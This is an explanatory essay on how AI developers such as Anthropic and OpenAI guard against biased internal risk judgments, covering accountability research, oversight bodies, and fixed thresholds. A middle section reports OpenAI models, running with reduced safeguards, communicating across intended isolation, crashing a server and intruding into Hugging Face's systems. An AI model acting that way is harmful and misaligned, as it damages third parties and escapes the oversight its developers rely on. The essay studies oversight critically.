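# Institutional safeguards against biased risk judgment at AI developers

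## How does bias enter a risk judgment, and what could correct it?

Institutional safeguards against biased risk judgment bring in people who do not benefit from a reassuring answer to help judge a risk, or limit the discretion of people who do benefit. Medicine, aviation, nuclear engineering and finance all use them. Some clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, independent of the trial's sponsor, that reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue. Banks have internal auditors who test risk controls and report to the board.

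The same problem arises at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do much of the assessment of how dangerous their own models are, and they decide when to release them. The assessors often own shares in the company, have careers there and believe in what it is building, which gives them reasons to find a model "safe enough".

### One release decision

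A hypothetical developer has a model ready to release, and a rival is due to launch in three weeks. The developer's six-person risk team has to judge whether the model could do serious harm.

The team starts by listing dangers. It includes the model's potential to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but drops the possibility that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The team's reason is that none of its members has a good way to measure this. That is true, but the dropped item is also the one most likely to delay the launch.

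For cyberattacks, the team picks 25 hacking tasks and gives the model two hours on each. A determined criminal would give it days, but the computers are needed for the launch. The team must also set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company will require stronger safeguards. Two members had been arguing for a third of the tasks, but after the model solves around 40 percent in a pilot run, the team settles on half.

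In the full run, the model solves 12 of the 25 tasks, or 48 percent. The team counts the other 13 as misses, including three on which the testing software crashed. One success among those three would have raised the score to 52 percent and put the model over the threshold.

The team mentions the crashes on page nine of its memo. To shorten the memo to half a page, the head of safety keeps "below threshold" and leaves out the crashes. The chief executive sees one line in a table of launch items and approves the release.

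Nobody here said anything false. Each choice has a decent reason behind it, and a reviewer looking at it alone would probably accept it. But the choices all bias the result in the same direction, and someone who only checks the arithmetic behind the 12 out of 25 at the end will find it correct. A committee that sees only the memo cannot add back a danger the team left off the list, and even a completely honest memo doesn't help if the chief executive never reads page nine.

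### Motivated reasoning and its lookalikes

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave the standard psychological account. People who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes build new theories out of what they find. They usually do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". But they still need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot construct one, they often accept the unwelcome answer.

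If Kunda is right, the less clear the evidence is, the more room there is for bias. The team had plenty of room for a biased interpretation when the model solved 12 of the 25 tasks with three crashes, but would have had none if it had solved 24.

Bias differs from lying. The threat of discovery might deter a liar on the team, who would know that the crashes mattered and hide them, but it does much less to deter someone who sincerely thinks the crashes are a technicality. Bias also differs from honest error, which scatters in both directions. One way to tell bias from honest error is to ask what the team would have done with 13 successes and three crashes. If it would have rerun the tests at 13 but not at 12, its error leans in one direction.

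Insiders may favor the reassuring reading because they have better information than outsiders. For example, the engineers may know that the three crashed tasks closely resemble others on which the model always fails. If so, the reassuring reading is right, and an outsider who overrules it makes the decision worse. Outsiders can't tell from a single decision whether the insiders were biased or well informed. To find out, they would have to compare a series of decisions with what happened afterwards.

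### Why adding insiders does not help

A natural response is to ask more people. Suppose *n* insiders each estimate the risk on some numerical scale. Each estimate misses the truth by a bias *b* that they all share, plus a personal error that averages zero and has variance *s*². Any two people's personal errors have correlation *r*, since colleagues read the same test results and talk to each other. The average of the *n* estimates misses by *b* plus the average personal error. The variance of that average comes from *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², all divided by *n*²:

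[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Mean squared error, the average of the squared miss, equals squared bias plus variance:

**MSE = *b*² + *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]**

Only the term (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks as the group grows. With *b* = 1, *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, one insider has a mean squared error of 2. Sixteen insiders reduce it to about 1.53, and an infinite number would reduce it only to 1.5. This limit matters when a developer surveys its staff about what a model can do. An outsider who has no bias but knows less, so that *s* = 1.2, has a mean squared error of 1.44, which is lower than any number of insiders can achieve.

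The outsider wins only narrowly, and the result depends on the numbers. If the insiders' bias were halved to 0.5, the sixteen would score 0.78 and easily beat the outsider. If the bias stayed at 1 but the outsider knew less, with *s* = 1.5, the outsider would score 2.25 and lose. With the bias at 1, the two sides tie when *s* is about 1.24. So independence is worth some loss of knowledge, but not much in this example.

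The outsider can also become biased if the insiders choose which tests the outsider sees. If that selection introduces a bias of 0.4, the outsider's mean squared error rises to 1.60 and the advantage over the insiders disappears. Giving equal weight to the insiders' average and an unbiased outsider's estimate lowers the mean squared error to about 0.74, provided their personal errors are unrelated. That is a strong assumption when both work from the same tests.

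Squared error also penalizes an overestimate of risk as heavily as an equally large underestimate. Few people would accept that for catastrophic risks, and penalizing underestimates more heavily would help the outsider.

### Does having to answer for a judgment improve it?

A cheaper option is to keep the insiders and require them to justify their judgments, which psychologists call accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, restate the review's list of conditions that make people feel accountable: someone is watching them, others can trace their actions to them, they will have to give reasons, or they will face consequences based on an assessment of their performance.

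According to the review, having to justify oneself helps most when people learn of it before they form a view, cannot guess what the audience wants to hear, and face an audience that cares more about their reasoning than their conclusion. They also have to regard the demand as legitimate. Gill and colleagues note that accountability can backfire when they do not.

In the experiment that shows this most clearly, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their views to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a position.

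People who knew their audience's politics moved their stated positions towards the audience's. Those who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. People who had already taken a position and had to answer for it put most of their effort into defending it, which the researchers called "defensive bolstering". The conformity may not last. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that some people make "elastic-band shifts", moving to the audience's position and snapping back when the audience disappears.

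Timing also mattered in experiments by Tetlock that Kunda reviewed. Telling people that they would have to justify a judgment reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them after they saw the evidence but before they made the judgment had no effect.

In the invented release, the risk team knows what the chief executive hopes to hear, and by launch week it has spent months defending its tests and its threshold. A tough question-and-answer session at that point reproduces the conditions for conformity and bolstering. Tetlock and colleagues describe a study of a similar situation by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

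Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, summarised 266 experiments and found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions. But 83 percent of this research took place in laboratories and 73 percent used students, according to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), which reports an experiment on professional regulators. Regulators who expected to explain themselves took longer over a case with conflicting information, recalled it more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. These results are encouraging, but the errors they concern are failures of attention, and the regulators had no financial stake in the answer.

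Accountability seems to work less well when people have interests at stake. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising professionals in a simulated meeting sometimes favoured information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that holding people accountable, whether for their reasoning or for their results, did not significantly improve their moral judgments of others. A likely reason appears in the summary of past work in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, which says that accountability helps when the bias comes from overlooking relevant cues. Someone with a stake in a release may have considered every cue but weighed them to suit their own interests.

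Researchers disagree about whether people should be held accountable for their reasoning or for its outcomes. Most laboratory work favours judging people on their reasoning, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that this transfers to organisations. Laboratory participants think hard because they usually do not know what their evaluators count as good reasoning, whereas employees do know and can simply follow the approved procedure, even if it is defective.

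*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast up to 137 world events. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability given to each possible answer and the outcome (1 if that answer proved correct, 0 if not), then adds up the squares. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 75 percent to the correct answer scores 0.125.

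The pooled forecasts of people held accountable for accuracy scored 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.33 for those judged on reasoning and 0.30 for those judged on both. However, people judged on reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but that comparison is weaker because its members had joined by a different route. The forecasters also heard how they had done about three times a month, while a team judging catastrophic risk gets no comparable feedback.

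### Five properties for comparing safeguards

If making insiders explain themselves is not enough, somebody or something else has to do part of the correcting. Five properties matter.

- No stake in the outcome. The reviewer's pay, shares, career and earlier public statements do not depend on the release going ahead. This is the property that reduces *b*.
- Access to the evidence. This has to include the raw results, the crashed runs and the list of dangers the team decided not to test. A reviewer who sees only the memo takes on the bias of whoever wrote it.
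- Competence. An outsider who cannot tell a weak test from a strong one has a large *s*, and may lose to biased insiders for that reason alone.
- Power to stop. The reviewer can hold up the release, or at least make it costly for the company to go ahead regardless.
- Protection from removal. The people who want the release cannot dismiss the reviewer, cut the budget or decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome answer. Without this, a reviewer who starts with no stake soon acquires one.

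Risk assessors are fully independent when they do not share the stakes of the people who want the product released and are not appointed, paid or pressured by them. This independence tends to make access and competence harder to secure, because the people who know a model best mostly work for the company that built it.

### What would count as evidence

A review committee succeeds if it makes a company's risk judgments more accurate, and in particular if it corrects a tendency to underestimate risk. Setting up the committee does not show that this has happened. Delayed releases are only weak evidence, since a committee that objected to everything would also cause delays.

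The most direct evidence that a safeguard corrects bias comes from comparing insiders' forecasts with outcomes. If a safety team gives a 5 percent chance to each of 40 possible bad findings, it should expect about two. If eight turn up, the team was optimistic, and a safeguard that brought its forecasts into line with the results would have corrected that optimism. Researchers can also choose at random which judgments go through the safeguard. They have run experiments of this kind on loan officers, whose ratings of borrowers changed with their pay. Where randomisation isn't possible, a before-and-after comparison can still be credible if it includes similar organisations that did not adopt the safeguard, since an industry may be getting safer for other reasons.

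A developer's track record is almost no help in judging its estimates of catastrophic risk. If insiders put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and critics put it at 1 in 100, ten years without a disaster would have a probability of about 99 percent on the insiders' estimate and 90 percent on the critics'. A decade without a disaster would therefore favour the insiders' estimate by a factor of only 1.09. Scoring a developer's judgment sooner requires predictions that resolve quickly, such as whether outside testers will get around a new model's protections within a week, but skill at these may not carry over to predicting rare disasters.

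## Who judges catastrophic risk at AI developers today?

At the largest AI developers, employees test a model and write the risk assessment, and the chief executive or other senior managers make the final decision on whether to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a body outside management with some power to intervene. Both companies have published enough about their procedures for readers to trace a decision from the first tests to the release.

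### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months that assesses how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's own specialists assess the models and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult outside experts they trust.

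The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for developing and releasing models can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission.

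In the hypothetical release, the head of safety left the crashed tests out of a memo when shortening it. That would be harder at Anthropic, because staff objections go to the board with the report. But the board and the Trust normally read them only after management has decided.

The one exception is when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that its models add little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. A veto makes sense here because a company in a race will easily believe that holding back would achieve nothing.

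The special procedure, with its veto, applies only when Anthropic has determined that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and is relying on the comparison with rivals to proceed anyway. If the chief executive and the officer sincerely conclude that the absolute risk is low, they can approve the report themselves. Motivated reasoning would push them towards that conclusion, so the check is weakest when they underestimate the risk, which is when it is most needed.

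Anthropic does not write a new risk report for every model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The next risk report then reviews whether the decision to start using the model was reasonable, so the fuller account of some internal uses comes after they have begun.

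Other employees also act as a check. At least 200 receive the complete report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance did, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. The rest now get a version with minimal redactions. These readers know enough to spot a bad argument, but most have the same stakes in the company as the people who wrote the report. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

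About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers do not examine whether the resulting judgments were right.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust after the share listing

Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 as a group of people with no financial stake in the company who would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. The scaling policy gives the Trust more specific powers over risk. Since April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The company also has to brief it regularly. The right to request a review is valuable because the Trust can use it without waiting for management to classify a model as dangerous.

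However, the board can amend the policy that gives the Trust these powers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board does not need the Trust's consent, even to remove the Trust's veto.

Control of the board therefore matters, and Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 drew attention to who has it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that US law requires before a listing, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it two days later in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In his reading, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, Class F. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Trust, which takes charge only once enough founders have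 left.

If that reading is right, the Trust's say over board seats does not determine who controls Anthropic while the founders remain. The filing lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and co-founder. One of the two people who approve the risk reports would then belong to the group that can overrule the Trust, which is meant to check them.

Mowshowitz also doubts the Trust's competence, because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees without technical knowledge could still ask for an outside review, but they would have to recognise when they needed one.

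### OpenAI's advisers, managers and committee

OpenAI puts an advisory group between the testers and the chief executive. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a capability threshold. Staff send the results, with any observations that should affect their interpretation, to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study, such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside laboratory.

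The hypothetical team's result, just below its threshold, would reach this group with a mention of the three crashes if the staff thought them worth noting. The group could order more tests or recommend no further action.

If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write another report on its safeguards and the risk that remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable advice for an engineering team, but it is odd for this group because its job may require disrupting a launch.

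The group's recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI also states that leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". An executive who dislikes the group's answers can therefore ignore them or appoint different members when the terms end.

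Above the chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, explains the ones that concern safety:

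- When company directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee can require protective measures, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.

The right of approval gives OpenAI's committee broader power than Anthropic's board and Trust have under the scaling policy, because the committee can stop a release however management justifies it. But the committee has to learn of the problem and choose to act. OpenAI has not published the contract that grants this right and, according to Not For Private Gain, has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

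OpenAI kept the rest of the chain in place after the restructuring. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, and that document refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of how the company decides on releases.

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. But an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Constantin worries that no single team considers all the risks together, so a danger outside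 those subjects could go untested. Having one executive over all the leaders reduces that risk if the executive has time to look for gaps.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI added requirements to the earlier steps in autumn 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI dated September 28, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

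OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, distinguishes research, use by the company's own staff and release to the public. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

Both changes address weaknesses in the hypothetical release. A review before staff use takes place well ahead of launch week, while fewer people have a position to defend. A safety case shifts the burden of proof, because its writers have to show that the model is safe rather than report that the tests found no danger. If nobody tested for a danger, the argument would have a gap that a careful reader might notice.

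But employees still write the safety case, and it only works as a safeguard if its readers are free to reject an unconvincing argument. OpenAI has begun to bring in such readers. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are starting to work inside the company.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that developers' policies share.

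The four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that kept risk decisions with people who work for the company, but they organized oversight differently. Google DeepMind had internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, approve its response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. Microsoft assigned the decision to executive officers or their delegates, with further oversight from internal audit and the board. Meta left approval to a leadership team that could first ask for more tests or protections. xAI planned to name "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

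### What has OpenAI's committee stopped?

The best public evidence about the committee is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that on two occasions the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed releases. Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

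So the committee has used its power, and it can slow a release just by asking questions. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee did so. It may have caught an overoptimistic judgment, or it may have been waiting for paperwork. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because management may respect the committee or may have faced only delays that barely inconvenienced it.

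### Who knew before the Hugging Face intrusion?

During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test two months after the testimony, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards to allow a full test of their abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

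Not For Private Gain pieced together what people at OpenAI knew beforehand, mostly from the company's own disclosures:

- In May, a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The team did not understand the significance.
- On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the test. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".
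- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible.

Some staff therefore had warning signs for about two months, and at least twice somebody decided to carry on. One employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People who run such tests must see plenty of strange behaviour that leads nowhere, so it is easy to judge the responders too harshly in hindsight. Still, their decision in June resembles the small, defensible choices in the invented release.

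Not For Private Gain could not find out whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier failures or had any part in the decisions. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation. If nobody told the committee, it could not use its power to call a halt when one was needed, and if it was told before July 7, it let the tests resume.

The episode also exposed a gap in the chain. Most steps in the Preparedness Framework lead up to a deployment decision. OpenAI can apply them during development if it expects a severe risk at that stage, but the important decisions in June and July were whether to interrupt a test and when to restart it. People close to the work made those decisions under time pressure, and there was no release memo for anyone above them to question.

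OpenAI addressed part of this problem in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, the company halts the process unless safety and research staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Halting is now the default, whereas in June the responders needed a reason to stop. The new rule limits the discretion of the people most tempted to continue, and it doesn't require the committee's attention.

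The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and started rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the intrusion and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework.

### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI insiders then reached two unwelcome conclusions in a month. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Critics complained that OpenAI had not yet updated its framework with safeguards for that level. Later that month, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as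 its developers intend.

These decisions are evidence that a company's own staff will not always find a way to say yes. They fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, since clear test failures are hard to explain away.

The circumstances were unusual, though. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the delay came amid a wider push in the industry to slow increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. OpenAI had also just had a very public failure. A second one would have hurt the company, so its commercial interest was more closely aligned with the public's than usual. The decision to withhold the model is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would handle a borderline result under ordinary circumstances.

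### Can the committee do its job?

Critics mainly object that the nonprofit's board and the company's board have almost the same members. When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. In July it had instead added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

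Among these directors, only Altman works for OpenAI, so the others are independent by the usual corporate definition. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training in their separate duties. Even after this training, a director who supported a release schedule on the company's board has a stake in it, and may find it awkward to delay the release on behalf of the nonprofit.

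The second objection is that the committee's members are part-time and may lack staff. The critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight, though it has hired people to give out grants. In the same trial as Kolter, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The company may be lending the committee staff under an unpublished agreement. If the committee has no staff, the objection is serious, because part-time directors without staff mostly have to rely on what the company chooses to send them. Staff on loan from the company would help with the workload but would not fully solve that problem.

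The critics also regard the governance framework of May 2026 as a diluted version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI states in the new framework that both apply, and that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its own practices exceed legal requirements, so the stricter commitments remain but are voluntary.

Anthropic largely accepts the principle behind such criticism. It writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide this for the company's own models.

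## Does fixing tests and thresholds in advance prevent rationalisation?

A developer can restrain its own managers without bringing in anyone new by deciding which test result would stop a release before it knows the result. In the hypothetical release, the team chose its threshold after seeing a pilot run. If it had committed before the pilot to a threshold of one third of the hacking tasks, the model's final score would have exceeded it however anyone counted the crashes.

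The standard has to be precise, because people who have seen the result will decide anything it leaves open, such as how long the model gets for each task and what to do about a crashed run. It also has to be hard to change, or the team can lower it on launch day. A biased team can still write a lenient standard, but before the tests it doesn't know which kind of leniency it will need.

### Trials that had to name their outcome

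Medical researchers have tried fixing tests in advance on a large scale through trial registration. They enter a trial in a public database and name its primary outcome, the main measure by which the treatment will be judged. Otherwise, they could measure many outcomes and report the best one. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

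*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

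Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, they might have reported success in almost half of the trials, not far from the earlier rate.

Registration isn't the only possible cause of the drop. Kaplan and Irvin could largely rule out tougher comparisons, since about 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. Because registration coincides exactly with the change of period, Kaplan and Irvin cannot separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000, and they do not claim that it caused the drop.

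The evidence from cancer research is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones, even after the researchers allowed for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship.

Psychology has a stricter version, the registered report. A journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

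That gap is large, but it combines several effects. Registered reports stop researchers from adjusting their hypotheses, but they also stop journals from rejecting disappointing results, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they are less sure of. The evidence is mixed on whether psychologists report fewer positive results when they post a plan online without a journal reviewing it first. So it probably matters that someone else reviews the plan and that the researchers gain nothing from a positive result. An AI developer that publishes its own thresholds has no outside reviewer and still gains from a favourable result.

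### Correcting a forecast by the record of similar projects

Fixed rules can also correct an estimate. In reference-class forecasting, planners set aside the details of their own project, collect the results of similar finished projects, and adjust their estimate by the usual error in those projects' estimates.

The British Treasury introduced a version of this in 2003. It tells departments to add an "optimism-bias uplift" to a project's estimated cost, based on a study of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. For unusual civil engineering, such as a difficult tunnel, the uplift on construction costs starts at 66 percent, so a tunnel that its planners expect to cost £100 million goes into the appraisal at £166 million. The planners can reduce the uplift by showing that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. If they persuade reviewers that they have dealt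 with causes that account for half of the uplift, it falls to 33 percent and the tunnel to £133 million.

The starting figure is hard to dispute because it comes from other people's projects. The reduction depends on the planners' own judgment, and they have a strong incentive to believe they have managed their risks well.

In 2013 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that over-optimism was still widespread in government projects. In 2020 the Department for Transport had its own uplifts re-estimated and found that the 3 percent it had been adding to road costs at final approval was much too low. Even if overruns fell, that would not by itself show that estimates had improved, because a bigger budget is harder to exceed.

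AI developers could use the method for events that happen often. If outside testers had broken the protections on eight of a company's last ten models within a week of launch, a forecast of a 10 percent chance of the same happening to the next one would need a very good explanation. But there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate an uplift.

### Anthropic's thresholds, 2023 to 2026

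In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind for frontier AI. The framework defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level whose protections were not ready.

Anthropic's policy always let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. At first, it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed it when any rival was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

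Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It also made protection against model theft by state-backed hackers an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic removed a threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Reaching that threshold would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold for AI research is much higher and covers models that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added risk reports and a public roadmap of dated safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

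Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it partly on competitive grounds in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon need security good enough to stop state-backed hackers, because its leaders thought models could well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without something like a pause, possibly for years, and thought it would be a mistake to pause while rivals carried on.

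A second argument is that tests may not clearly show whether a model is dangerous. The original policy assumed that they would. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping with weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thinks that a company that halted during it would appear to be raising a false alarm.

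The most awkward objection for supporters of fixed thresholds is that the thresholds can themselves create bias. If crossing a threshold has severe consequences for the company, staff who cannot move the threshold have a strong reason to find that the model falls short of it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Karnofsky's description of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. A company can respond by making the consequences milder or by giving the measurement to people with no stake in the result, and Anthropic mostly did the former.

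Despite these complaints, Karnofsky credits the old policy with making many busy teams cooperate on protecting Claude against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have protected Claude as well against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is an insider's opinion, but it comes from the person who argued for replacing the policy.

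### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics object that people relied on the commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that some made important decisions because of it. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

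Both accounts can be true. The text allowed Anthropic to change course, while its employees encouraged people to trust that it wouldn't. This makes Anthropic's future commitments less credible, including those in version 3.0.

Mowshowitz also objects to what replaced the thresholds. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have controlled certain risks, and it presumably judges its own argument. This is a step backwards in precision, because a team that misses a numerical threshold at least has to notice, even if the number is wrong.

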